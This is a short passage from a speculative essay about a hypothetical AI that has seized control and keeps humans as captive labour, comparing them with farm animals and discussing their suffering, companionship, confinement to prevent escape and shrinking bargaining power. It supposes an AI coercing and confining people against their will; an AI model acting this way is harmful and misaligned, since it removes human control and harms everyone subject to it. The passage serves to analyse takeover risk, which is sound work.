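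Humans are slow to replace. A hen starts laying at about five months, while a child needs many years before she can do skilled work. An AI that expected to need people for a century would therefore have a strong reason to keep its workers healthy, as Myanma Timber Enterprise does with its elephants. But because humans live longer than most farm animals, bad conditions could also last longer. A meat chicken suffers for about six weeks, while a person might suffer for 50 years, or much longer if the AI learned to stop ageing.

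Captives can make some of their own happiness if they have company and a little free time. They can joke, pray, fall in love and look after one another, all of which uses few of the keeper's resources. An indifferent AI would allow this as long as it didn't interfere with the work, so human workers living together might fare better than we would expect from their material conditions. If the AI kept them in separate cells to make escape harder, they would lose nearly all of this happiness.

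Several of these advantages depend on what people can offer or withhold. A worker who can strike, sabotage a machine or withhold a skill has bargaining power, but that power shrinks as the AI needs her less, even though she would understand her situation just as well.
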